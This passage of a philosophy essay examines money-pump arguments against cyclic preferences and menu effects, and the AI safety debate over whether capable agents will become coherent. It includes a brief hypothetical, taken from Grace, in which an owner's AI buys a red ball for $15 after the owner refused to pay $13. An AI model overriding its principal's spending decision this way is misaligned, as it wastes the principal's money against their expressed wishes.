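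Foresight stops this pump, as it stops the standard one. Suppose the program knows the hotel's plan and uses backward induction. It predicts that if it changes to b, it will later see a list of only a and b, and will pay to change back. It would then have room a and $2 less, whereas it can keep its reservation for room a for free, so it has no reason to change to b. It might conceivably take c instead, because pairwise preferences don't determine what this kind of agent picks from three options. But then it would end up with a different room, and would not have paid for one it already had.

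### Paying to keep an option off the menu

The second pump works on an agent that looks ahead. Like the upfront pump, it starts with an offer to end the dealings for a price. The program holds room a, knows everything that will happen, and faces at most two choices:

1. Pay $1 to end all dealings and keep room a, or go on.
2. After going on, choose freely from a, b and c, with no fee.

At the second step, the program would take room b, because all three rooms are on the list. So at the first step, the choice seems to be between paying $1 extra for room a and getting room b. The program prefers a to b when those are the only two options, and we can suppose that it would still prefer a at $1 more, so it pays the dollar. If it had gone on to the second step and kept a, it would have had the same room without paying the extra dollar.

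People sometimes behave like this. A dieter might pay a waiter a dollar to keep the dessert trolley away, knowing that they would take a slice of cake if they saw it. They could go without cake for free by declining it, but they do not trust themselves to do that.

The argument needs only the limited form of backward induction that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz used for the upfront pump. If going on were rational, the program would reach the second step without having made a mistake and would take b, so it never has to predict what it would do after a mistake.

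In this design, the hotel can raise the price only to the most that the program would pay to have a instead of b. In the long series of offers that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz constructed, by contrast, an agent with suitable cyclic preferences can lose any amount.

### What is on the menu at the first step

Unlike the pumps against cycles, the second pump assumes that at the first step the program compares only a minus $1 and b, as if c were not on the menu. But the program could still get c by going on and choosing it. If it counts every ending it could still reach, its menu at the first step has four options: a, a minus $1, b and c. Since it chooses b when c is available, it may well go on, take b and pay nothing.

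Gustafsson's pumps also reduce each step to a comparison between two endings. This is harmless in his case because he holds the agent's preferences between any two options constant throughout the trades. If an agent has menu effects, its preference between a and b depends on what else is available, so we can't say which preference applies at the first step until we know what counts as available there.

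One of Gustafsson's premises is that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. This premise allows c to affect the program's choice at the first step, because the program can still reach c then. Ruling out that effect requires the further premise that an option the agent expects not to take later should not affect its choice now.

The hotel can't avoid the problem by redesigning the offers either. If the second list contained only a and b, the program would keep a for free. If going on led straight to b, with no second choice, a would not be available for free, and paying $1 for it would not be a mistake. The second list must include c so that the program will take b, and a so that the dollar counts as wasted. At the first step, a and c are in the same position, because the program could have either by going on and expects to choose neither. Yet anyone who uses the pump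 as an argument has to count a as available but not c.

A defender of the pump could reply that these are separate questions, because whether the program could have kept a for free depends on which plans it could have carried out, while what it should do at the first step depends on what it predicts. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't explain why c should make no difference to the comparison between a minus $1 and b. The premise that c makes no difference is very close to IIA, applied to options that will appear later instead of those available now. Levy's objection to the version of the transitivity argument without trades was similar, since that version also relied on IIA.

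The premise is still true of some agents. If the booking program reacts only to the rooms on its screen, then c cannot affect it before the hotel displays c. If such a program also looks ahead, it will pay the dollar. The pump therefore works on agents whose menu effects depend on the options currently in front of them, but not on agents that take all the possible endings into account from the start, which is roughly what Ahmed's policy of self-regulation recommends.

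A formal result also counts against the claim that every violator of IIA is exploitable. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) precisely defined invulnerability to money pumps and a second requirement, which they called maximal opportunism. They proved that an agent can meet both while satisfying none of the standard assumptions about consistent behaviour. They had to combine maximal opportunism with two more conditions to prove that an agent's choices must follow a single ordering. Gustafsson notes that they also suggested an idea similar to self-regulation.

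### When the menu changes what an option is

The main objection to IIA is that adding an option can change the options that were already there. Amartya Sen gave a well-known example in 1993. A guest is offered a basket with one apple left and takes nothing, because taking the last apple would be greedy. If the basket contains two apples, the same guest takes one. Adding the second apple changes the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing, which looks like a violation of IIA, but the guest doesn't seem irrational.

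Neither pump works on this guest. In the first, the guest pays $1 for an apple while there are two in the basket, and the host then removes the other one. The guest has already taken an apple politely and has no reason to pay to put it back. In the second pump, the guest can pay $1 to end up with nothing, or go on to a basket with two apples. The guest knows that taking one of two apples isn't greedy and would rather have that apple than lose a dollar and have nothing, so the guest goes on without paying. The premise about the first step is false here because the second apple matters to the guest even before it is available.

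Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Someone would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, they go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These choices form a cycle if staying at home is the same option in both cases, but not if staying at home instead of going to Rome is a different option from staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

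Options can also carry information. *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences* (Kirchsteiger and Puppe, 1996) describes a woman who eats at a different restaurant on each of three evenings in an unfamiliar city in 1957. The first offers salmon at $2.50 and steak at $4.00. She doesn't trust the place to cook a good steak, so she orders salmon. The second offers salmon and frog legs, and she orders frog legs. The third offers frog legs and steak, and she orders steak because she takes frog legs on a menu as a sign of a good kitchen.

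Her choices form a cycle, but her preferences are transitive. She likes a good steak best, then frog legs, then salmon, then a bad steak. An observer who could tell which steak she expected would see no cycle. Kirchsteiger and Puppe point out that inspecting the steaks would not help the observer, because her choices depend on what she believes about the steaks, and the two steaks might be identical.

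They also proved that very small differences in belief can be enough. In their model, a chooser is unsure about the quality of three options, x, y and z, and assigns a probability to each of the six possible rankings without ties. These probabilities may depend on which pair is on the menu. The chooser can use any fixed rule for turning beliefs into choices, as long as it picks the better option from a pair whenever it is certain which is better. For every such rule, the beliefs for the three menus can be arbitrarily close to identical and still lead the chooser to pick x over y, y over z and z over x.

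Suppose a chooser picks whichever option is more likely to be better, and initially considers all six rankings of x, y and z equally likely. Each option then has a 50% chance of being better than any other. If seeing x and y together raises the chance that x is better to 50.1%, the chooser picks x. If seeing the other two pairs shifts its beliefs just as much towards y over z and z over x, its choices form a cycle. Kirchsteiger and Puppe used a version of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that every permitted rule has some combination of beliefs that produces a cycle.

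The theorem does not imply that every small difference in belief will produce a cycle. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point will not make a chooser of this kind start cycling if it is 90% sure that x is the best option and y the second best. But under mild further assumptions, the beliefs that produce cycles fill a region of the space of possible beliefs, so cycles don't require an exact coincidence. If the menu has no effect on beliefs, some rules, such as following whichever ranking is most likely, never produce a cycle.

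Information of this kind does not expose the woman to either pump, since both require her to know every offer in advance. If she knows that the restaurant will offer frog legs later, she already has evidence that the kitchen is good and will want the steak from the start. If the waiter brings a menu with frog legs and then says that they have run out, she still has the evidence. A restaurant could sell bad steaks by listing frog legs it never intends to serve, but such deception is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense.

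An online post, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, gives an example in which the extra information is purely mathematical. One option is a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2, and the other is a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. Most people cannot factor the number in their heads. Prime numbers above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so they might reasonably guess that the £30 bet has at most a one-in-four chance of winning and prefer the £10 bet. Then someone adds a £5 bet that 71 × 83 × 173 = 1,019,489. Anyone who checks the multiplication finds that it is correct and that the £30 bet is certain to win. The £5 bet is worth the least, but seeing it gives them a good reason to switch from the £10 bet to the £30 bet.

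Regret raises a different problem, because it depends on the option that the agent turned down. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies agents that care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one of its examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 if its outcome is better than the one the other option would have produced, and 0 if not. Given two independent lotteries, this agent picks the one that is more likely to beat the other. This can produce a cycle, as a standard set of unusual dice shows:

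| Die | Equally likely numbers | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, in five cases out of nine |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, in five cases out of nine |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, in five cases out of nine |

The agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It maximises expected utility in each choice, but the utility of rolling a 7 depends on what the other die shows. The cycle appears when we record which die the agent picked but not which die it turned down.

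### Preferences and their alternatives

Hansson (1999) argued in *Preferences and Alternatives* that a preference is not precise until we specify the set of alternatives it covers, just as a mathematical relation is not fully defined until we say which things it applies to. In one of his examples, Bill is more comfortable with a tie than without one, but he cares more about dressing like his boss, who doesn't wear one. Bill can truthfully say that he prefers to wear a tie at work, meaning that he would like to if his boss did too, and also that he prefers not to, given how his boss dresses. These statements are consistent because they are about different situations.

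Hansson applied this to the money pump. In his version of the standard pump, a dealer charges a stamp collector 10 cents for each swap around a cycle of three stamps, a, b and c. These trades depend on preferences between combinations of a stamp and a sum of money, such as c with 10 cents paid and a with nothing paid. Hansson objected that we can't simply derive these preferences from preferences between the stamps alone. A rational person saves effort by not working out every comparison in advance, and may need to think again when offered a new kind of combination. In his view, the preferences that make up the pump never exist at the same time.

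Gustafsson replies that in his pumps, the agent knows the whole series of offers from the beginning, so it can form preferences about the combinations before the first trade. If those preferences are cyclic, the agent has them all at the same time, and Hansson's objection fails.

The reply is less effective for IIA. An agent can know every menu it will face and still rank a above b on one and b above a on another. On Hansson's account, these are two preference relations with different sets of alternatives, and the agent can hold both without contradiction. IIA requires the two relations to agree about a and b, which is a substantive requirement that needs its own argument.

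### When two outcomes count as the same

The obvious way to protect IIA from Sen's example is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are then different options, so the guest has not reversed any preference. But if we may add any detail we like, we can make any choices satisfy IIA. For the booking program, we could count "the $140 room when the site also lists a $100 room" and "the $140 room when it does not" as different options. If every description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus. IIA then rules out nothing, since it only restricts what happens to an option that stays available when the menu shrinks. We can remove cycles in the same way. The economist Paul Anand, whom Kirchsteiger and Puppe cite, showed that we can also redescribe any transitive behaviour as intransitive.

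Gustafsson's solution is to count two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Broome had proposed that two outcomes are different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson objects that some outcomes might be so unlike each other that a rational agent could not compare them. Nobody could then rationally prefer either one, so Broome's rule would count them as the same.

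Gustafsson applies his rule to the choice between home, Rome and the mountains. He thinks it is rational to care about being a coward, but not about which trip one turned down. Staying at home without being a coward is therefore a single outcome, whatever the alternative was. Someone might face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, for example if a sick relative needs them at home. Suppose they would still go mountaineering, but they prefer Rome to mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice to Rome. Their preferences then form a real cycle, and the upfront pump applies. So under this rule, someone whose only concern is cowardice has no cycle, but someone who cites the alternatives may still have one.

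It also has plausible implications for the two menu-change pumps. Room b has the same bed and the same price whether or not the site lists room c. If nothing else about the booking could reasonably matter to the company, rationality requires indifference between the two descriptions, and the program really has reversed its preference. At the first step of the second pump, the program would be paying to avoid an outcome that it will rank above a as soon as the list changes, although the outcome will be the same.

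An agent could try to avoid the money pump by caring about exploitation itself. It might prefer room a to room b, but prefer b to "room a minus $1 when I could have had a for free". Gustafsson argues that this preference is irrational, because a chance the agent has already passed up is a sunk cost. But at the first step of an upfront pump, the agent hasn't passed up anything yet. Gustafsson replies that it can already predict that it won't keep a for free, so it should treat that loss as one that will be sunk. This is one of the less convincing parts of his case, because an agent that had this preference would refuse to pay and would not be exploited.

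Moral beliefs make the rule harder to apply. Suppose a shop owner can afford to pay only a low wage, and she hires someone who needs the job. In another year she could also afford a fair wage, but would rather not spend that much. She believes that it is wrong to pay a low wage when she could pay a fair one, but that she has no duty to hire anyone, so she hires nobody. Her choice between hiring nobody and paying a low wage depends on whether she could pay a fair wage. This violates IIA if the options are just hiring nobody, hiring at a low wage and hiring at a fair wage.

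We can restore IIA by treating "paying a low wage wrongly" and "paying a low wage permissibly" as different outcomes. But then we have to know her moral views about every menu before we can say what her options are. A business partner who disagrees with her about fair wages would face different options, even with the same shop, applicant and money. This makes IIA much less useful for predicting what anyone will choose.

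The rule also means that behaviour alone cannot show that an agent has violated IIA. An employee who books hotel rooms for visiting clients might want to save money but think it insulting to put a client in the cheapest room on the list. Given a choice of a and b, the employee would book a, but given a, b and c, the employee would book b. The booking program makes the same choices, which resemble another of Sen's examples, in which a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If it is rational to care about insulting a client, the employee's choices are consistent. But if the program chooses only by each room's place in the price order, its choices violate IIA under Gustafsson's rule.

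The second pump distinguishes between these two agents if both look ahead. The employee can see that b will not be the cheapest room once the site lists c, and so continues and books b without paying the dollar. The program pays the dollar if it evaluates b as though c will never appear. But the pump itself does not establish that only one of them has a good reason, and people who disagree about what it is rational to care about will disagree about which menu effects are mistakes.

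## What the argument shows about artificial agents

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Writers on AI safety have used similar pumps to support the prediction that advanced AI systems will not have such preferences. Either conclusion could be true without the other. Cyclic preferences might be irrational and still be common in advanced AI systems, as they are in people. They might also be rational but disappear because the companies that build AI systems want to avoid losing money.

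The argument about rationality requires only that someone could exploit the agent, but a prediction about the agent also depends on whether anyone does. If the hotel-booking program never meets a hotel that adds and removes rooms to collect fees, it never loses money that way, and there is no loss for anyone to notice or fix. To predict what will happen to the program, we need to know how often it would lose money, how much it would lose, and who would do something about it.

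The prediction requires less in another respect. Gustafsson's pumps must work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance, but a company loses just as much money when the hotel hides its plans from the program. An agent that foresees the offers can avoid both the standard pump and the hotel that adds and removes room c, so these cases prove little about rationality. They could still cost an AI agent money if it doesn't know the offers in advance.

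The argument also assumes that a choice should depend only on the options the agent can still reach. As a description of how software chooses, this is false of any program designed to refuse offers because of an earlier plan.

### The case that capable systems become consistent

Steve Omohundro sketched the prediction in 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015). In this debate, an agent is usually called "coherent" if its preferences fit expected utility theory. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that prefers being in San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and that pays $50 for each taxi ride. After three rides it is back in Berkeley and has spent $150.

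The wasted $150 can lead to a correction even if the agent never recognises that its preferences are irrational. The agent might notice the waste and change itself, or its programmers might notice and change it. A training process that rewards good results would also tend to reinforce behaviour that avoids the round trip.

Yudkowsky predicts that people will not be able to foresee any large inconsistency that harms an agent, because the agent or its makers can easily remove any that people can easily spot. He does not expect the agent to be perfectly consistent, which would take too much computation. For example, it might give a mathematical statement a low probability, then think of a lemma that helps to prove it and give a higher probability to the statement and the lemma together. Yudkowsky also accepts that an inconsistency might survive if it does the agent no harm, or if the system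 gets its power from running known algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and its makers prevent it from improving itself.

An agent can stop wasting money without losing its cyclic preferences. If the taxi passenger learns to look ahead and knows that at most three rides are on offer, it takes one taxi to San Francisco and stays there. It spends $50 on a move it wanted and nothing on going in circles, but its preferences are as cyclic as before. A programmer could also cap the taxi budget or forbid return trips. Pressure to stop a loss favours the easiest repair, which may leave the preferences unchanged.

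*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways such pressure could act. The agent may have a reason to reform itself, its makers may have a reason to reform it, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes. It then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that were the reason for the upgrade.

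Grace was answering Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Likewise, the assistant program might have wanted exactly that sequence of gym deals. Grace replied that the program's internal workings matter too. If it wants its user to have both money and a good membership but weighs them differently at each step, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

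Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off eventually.

The comparison suggests that two programs with the same menu effect could develop differently. A booking program that picks room b because its goals of comfort and price conflict is like the second car. A program that takes the middle of three prices has no such conflict to resolve, so any pressure to change has to come from outside. Grace describes a case of outside pressure. An owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the owner's AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be consistent, but it and its owner could have done better together, so the owner has a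 reason to change it.

Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be consistent. An incentive may be too weak to have much effect, and hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans consistent. Grace also doubts that a truly inconsistent agent must, by its own standards, want to become consistent.

### Whether a theorem supports the prediction

Writers on AI safety often cited "coherence theorems" in support of the prediction. These theorems supposedly proved that an agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser risks following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem has this conclusion.

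The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. The theorem is not about losses. "Dutch book" theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents whose preferences violate such conditions can be led into guaranteed losses, but they rely on substantive premises that might be false.

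A critic replied by proving a small theorem of the disputed kind. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y. Suppose nobody can pump the agent, so no round trip makes it pay a positive total. Then if A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both positive, A(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise the trip from x to y to z and back to x would cost the agent money. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles. Expected utility theory also requires completeness and full transitivity.

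For cyclic preferences, this concession matters more than the rest of the dispute. Both sides agree that an agent with a cycle and fixed prices loses money if it accepts each trade separately. But the proof does not extend to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the function A takes only two situations as input and so cannot describe an agent that would pay to swap room a for room b only while room c is on the list.

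The critic acknowledged that the theorem rests on questionable assumptions. It assumes that the agent can put a price on every move and that these prices never change. It also assumes that the agent cannot be money-pumped, but an agent may not need to ensure this if nobody is there to exploit it. The critic thought, and Thornley agreed, that anyone arguing that AI is dangerous also has to explain why an AI system would pursue goals at all.

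Thornley also accepted that the most powerful agent people could build without understanding it well might be close to an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley was mainly disputing the claim that even if people built a powerful agent of some other kind, the threat of money pumps would probably turn it into a maximiser later.

### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines an argument that expected utility theory can help us predict the behaviour of AI systems roughly as capable as people. The argument has three premises: violating any axiom of the theory makes an agent exploitable, such systems will not be exploitable, and knowing that they maximise expected utility would help us predict what they do. Bales rejects all three premises.

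The first premise fails for continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.1% or 0.01%. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may look strange. The third premise fails for the reason Shah gave. If an agent pays a penny each to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, we can always suppose that it values bananas most at the first swap, carrots at the second and apples at the third. The theory is informative only if we know something about what the agent is likely to value.

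The second premise bears most directly on cycles. Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it seems. A money pump harms an agent only if someone runs it, and that party usually has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. If an agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. And if the agent's preferences are consistent, a would-be exploiter can often lie to it or use better information about the market instead.

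An agent can lose out without anyone exploiting it. In the online debate about Thornley's argument, one participant imagined an agent with cyclic preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it finds all three in one room, it may walk between them forever. Bales agrees that ordinary events can lead an agent round a loop, but he thinks this justifies only immunity to the loops that are likely to arise by themselves.

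Making a system consistent also takes effort that could go into something else, such as teaching it to reason about finance. If a system describes the world in fine detail, maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any system could perform, although an approximation may be feasible.

A less obvious drawback arises when an AI system helps to train its successor. Suppose the system prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. A successor with transitive preferences has to lack at least one of these, and might prefer a to c instead. It would then be willing to pay to get a instead of c, even though the original system prefers c. So it is unclear whether a system with cyclic preferences would want a successor with transitive ones. Bales notes that this applies only if the system cares about which outcome occurs and not about which agent brings it about.

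Existing institutions are also reasonable evidence that exploitable agents can survive competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, and democracies can go through a cycle as one government replaces another. Either their exploitability rarely does much harm, or it comes with benefits that outweigh the harm. But unlike a typical board, a program that buys through a booking site may well make hundreds of small trades with a counterparty that records each decision.

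Bales also suggests, more tentatively, that intelligence might make consistency harder. A more intelligent agent can have preferences about finer distinctions, so more of its preferences can conflict. Some researchers have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, although the gray jays' choices between raisins show that animals can be inconsistent too. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an online essay, goes further than Bales, arguing that the kind of coherence in these arguments is absent from all animals and unlikely to emerge from deep learning.

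Bales ends with the weaker prediction that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards consistency, mainly in situations they are likely to meet, and most strongly where someone is likely to exploit them. He adds that, with current methods, developers apply most of this pressure in training, so a system may be consistent in situations that resemble its training and less so elsewhere.

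Participants in the online debate disagreed about how much even this weaker claim implies. One defended money pumps as security arguments, which identify the properties an agent's preferences need to stay stable among adversaries. Another replied that competition had plausibly made humans partly consistent, but that it was not obvious what would do the same for advanced AI. The pressure towards consistency presumably depends on the agent's job. An agent that spends its principal's money in online shops deals with sellers who profit from its mistakes, unlike one that summarises documents.

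### Keeping to a plan

Even an agent that faces such sellers might avoid losses without changing its preferences, by making a plan and keeping to it. Edward McClennen introduced this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) notes that AI safety researchers often discuss an informal version called "updatelessness". In the upfront pump, a resolute candidate plans to refuse all three of the dean's offers, does so, and keeps the full professorship for free. The difficulty is that, at the third offer, the candidate has to refuse an assistant post that they prefer to the full professorship.

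Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a plan could have this effect, and rejects them all as replies to the money-pump argument.

| Version | What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | the agent follows the plan even when it prefers not to | it is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
| Revision | the agent's preferences change to fit the plan | an agent that must give up its preferences to escape has conceded the argument |
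| Constraint | the agent becomes unable to deviate | people who make plans can still break them |
| Second-order | a preference for steadfastness outweighs the others | the agent's overall preferences should already include it |
| Fine-grained | keeping to the plan becomes part of the outcome | a past decision alone gives no reason to care about the plan now |
| Conservative | the agent follows the plan unless it prefers not to | it does not stop the upfront pump, and deviating would not be irrational |

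Defenders of the counter-preferential version can say that the candidate does better by making and keeping the plan than by having no plan. Gustafsson replies that this is a good reason to make the plan, but not to follow it once the third offer arrives. By then, the alternative to following the plan is the assistant post, which the candidate prefers.

One participant in the online debate asked why choosing against a momentary preference is a drawback if it stops the agent from losing money. Resolute agents also do this in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor rewards people it expects to turn down some of the money later offered to them, and defenders of resolute choice count this as an advantage. Gustafsson could answer that success in one situation does not make the preferences rational. But the participant's point is decisive for someone who wants to know whether a program will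 lose money. If the program reliably refuses the third offer, the dean gets nothing, even if the refusal is irrational.

It is then unclear what the program prefers. Bales treats an AI system's preferences as dispositions to choose, because he wants to predict its behaviour. A program that accepts the assistant post when that is the only offer, but refuses it after two earlier refusals, has a disposition that depends on the history of the trades. We could describe it as having cyclic preferences and a plan, or as having preferences about whole histories. Gustafsson's objections to the counter-preferential and fine-grained versions would matter a great deal if we were judging the program's rationality, but it ends up with the same amount of money on either description.

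### Never choosing worse than an option already turned down

Thornley proposed a kind of plan-keeping for agents with preference gaps, meaning pairs of options they cannot compare. An agent that keeps plans in this way never chooses an option it considers worse than one it turned down earlier.

Suppose an agent cannot compare an apple with an orange, even if the apple comes with a $1 charge. It might swap its apple for the orange, then swap the orange for the apple with the charge, and so pay a dollar for the apple it started with. Thornley's policy allows the first swap but not the second, because the apple with the charge is worse than the apple the agent gave up. An agent that makes the first swap therefore keeps the orange, which it does not consider worse than the apple, with or without the charge.

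The policy also stops Gustafsson's more elaborate pump for gaps, in which a trader first offers to leave for $1. An agent following the policy will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the orange after refusing it for free. Since refusing no longer risks a worse outcome, a cautious agent has no reason to pay the first dollar.

Thornley proved that the policy never makes such an agent act against a strict preference if the agent knows the offers, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down x and must now choose between y and z. The policy forbids y because y is worse than x. Having to take z would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred y to z. But then z would also be worse than x, by transitivity. Everything the agent could get by turning down x would be worse than x, so an agent that looks ahead would have taken x.

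Of Gustafsson's versions, the conservative one is closest to this policy, since it too follows a plan only when the agent has no preference against it. He accepts that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that it does, because once the orange is gone, the agent has no reason to care that it once turned the orange down. This is a fair point about rationality, but it doesn't affect the prediction, because a developer can train or program an agent to follow the policy without first proving that rationality requires it.

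Critics challenged Thornley on whether such an agent keeps the gaps in its preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the agent has a reason to close them. They imagined ordering pizza together, with each able to veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they are stuck with mushroom. They could both gain by agreeing in advance to accept some of these swaps with a certain probability, and the agreement would make their joint preferences complete.

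Thornley replied that an agent following the policy does not need such an agreement. If it knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make at least the first trade, and so won't end up with mushroom. This reply assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. Thornley later became less convinced that this is a reasonable assumption for predicting what advanced AI systems will do. It is a strong assumption for an agent that shops online.

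*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a more general result with a similar rule. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and avoids any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier step. An agent with gaps that follows this rule never ends up following a plan worse than another it could have followed, even when it is uncertain about the future. A comment on the article objected that the agent still closes its gaps, only at the start, when it picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. The article answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water.

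The objection and the answer seem compatible. They involve the same behavior by the agent and differ on whether to call it completing a preference. The label doesn't affect whether the agent can be exploited, since the agent avoids the loss either way.

A different exchange concerned an agent whose behaviour looks odd even though no money pump is involved. The agent prefers a to b and b to c, and cannot compare a with c. It can have a for one cent or c for free. If it takes c, it can later pay a cent to swap c for b, and another to swap b for a. It foresees that taking c would lead to a at a cost of two cents, so it pays one cent for a now. Without the later swaps, it might have taken c. The agent thus pays to avoid the added options, much as the program in the previous section paid to keep room c off the list. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent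 never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had.

Cyclic preferences are harder for the policy. In the upfront pump, suppose the candidate refuses to pay $20 to keep the full professorship. The policy then forbids the associate post, which is worse than the refused offer, and the assistant post, which is worse than the associate post. So the candidate keeps the full professorship and pays nothing, but at the third offer they have to refuse a job they strictly prefer. Thornley's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes transitive strict preferences. The policy has become the counter-preferential version of resolute choice.

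The policy can even rule out every option for a candidate with cyclic preferences. If the candidate has turned down each of the three jobs at some point and must now take one, every job is worse than another they turned down. The theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* do not apply to this case, since they assume that no cycle contains a strict preference.

With menu effects, we first have to decide which ranking the policy should use. While the hotel lists all three rooms, the booking program pays $1 to switch from room a to b. The hotel then removes c and offers to switch the reservation back for another $1. The policy forbids going back, since having room a after paying $2 is worse than the free reservation for a that the program gave up. But the program also ranks b below a on the two-room list, so the policy seems to forbid keeping b as well.

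The program can avoid this problem if it keeps the ranking it gave an option when it turned that option down. It gave up a when all three rooms were listed and b ranked higher, so it is allowed to keep b. It has then paid only $1, for a switch it wanted. The same rule works against the pump in which the program can pay $1 to keep c off the list. When the program refuses that offer, c is not on its screen, so it ranks b below having room a and paying $1. It is therefore not allowed to take b later, and if c also ranks below having a and paying $1, it keeps a without paying.

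In both pumps, though, the agent has to act on an earlier preference instead of its current one. The policy can stop losses from cycles and menu effects, but only by making the agent choose something it likes less. It can stop losses from gaps in the agent's preferences without doing this. In every case, the agent also needs a record of what it has turned down.

### Programs that bind themselves

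Gustafsson objects to the constraint version of resolute choice partly because it gives an implausible account of what people can do. People sometimes break their resolutions, so someone who has resolved to refuse the assistant post can still accept it. Software can be constrained in the way people are not. A developer can write a check that rejects any second change to a reservation, and the booking program then cannot make one, whatever it prefers at the time.

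Gustafsson has another objection, which also applies to software. If the candidate can bind themselves to refuse the dean's offers, they have an option at the first step that the original pump did not include, so they have escaped from a different decision problem. He adds that we can include this option at a price. If binding costs $5, the candidate pays that to keep the full professorship instead of paying the dean $20. If it costs $30, they pay the dean as before.

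This reply is sound as a defence of the argument about rationality, which needs only one possible situation in which the agent cannot bind itself cheaply. It is much weaker as a prediction. If a company can add a check to its booking program for almost nothing, it does not matter to the company that the check would have been expensive in some other possible situation. If the check was in place before the first offer, the program never faces the original pump.

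It is less certain whether an AI system would add such a check by itself. Early versions of the prediction relied heavily on self-modification, since an AI system consists of code and might change itself more easily than a person could. Bales doubts that we should expect self-modification, and instead rests the prediction on human effort, selection and the use of AI in training. The system would also have to decide what to bind itself to, and an agent with cyclic preferences over three jobs has no best plan, because for each job there is another it prefers.

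Gustafsson discusses a rule that gives partial guidance in such cases. It eliminates an option if another option beats both that option and everything that option beats. The rule eliminates the full professorship minus $20, because the free full professorship beats it and everything it beats, but it leaves all three jobs as options. An agent that binds itself using this rule will avoid paying the dean but will still have to choose its job arbitrarily.

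Binding also has a practical drawback. A program that cannot change a reservation twice is safe from a hotel that adds and removes room c, but it will miss a better room that appears after the first change. A narrower check that rejects only a return to a room the program has already given up would mostly avoid this problem. It would stop the round trips without making the program's choices satisfy IIA.

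### Which agents the pressure reaches

The argument supports only a conditional prediction. An AI agent will tend to stop losing money through cycles or menu effects if it meets similar trades repeatedly, if it or its principal cares about the money, and if something corrects or penalizes the loss, such as training, a programmer or competition from other agents. When one of these conditions fails, the inconsistency may last indefinitely. One participant in the online debate suggested that people could worry less about an agent that is willing to waste resources, since it will compete less strongly for them. But if the agent is spending its principal's money, the principal still bears the loss.

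The conditions apply very differently to the two ways a hotel can use the booking program's menu effect. If a hotel keeps adding and removing room c, the company pays repeated fees that appear on its statement and gets nothing for them. A simple check would prevent these fees. If a hotel quietly deletes room c to sell the more expensive room, the company pays only one charge and gets a better room, and the statement doesn't show that a different list would have led to a different booking. Pressure to remove visible losses will probably eliminate the first kind of loss long before the second.

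## Agents that do not persist over time

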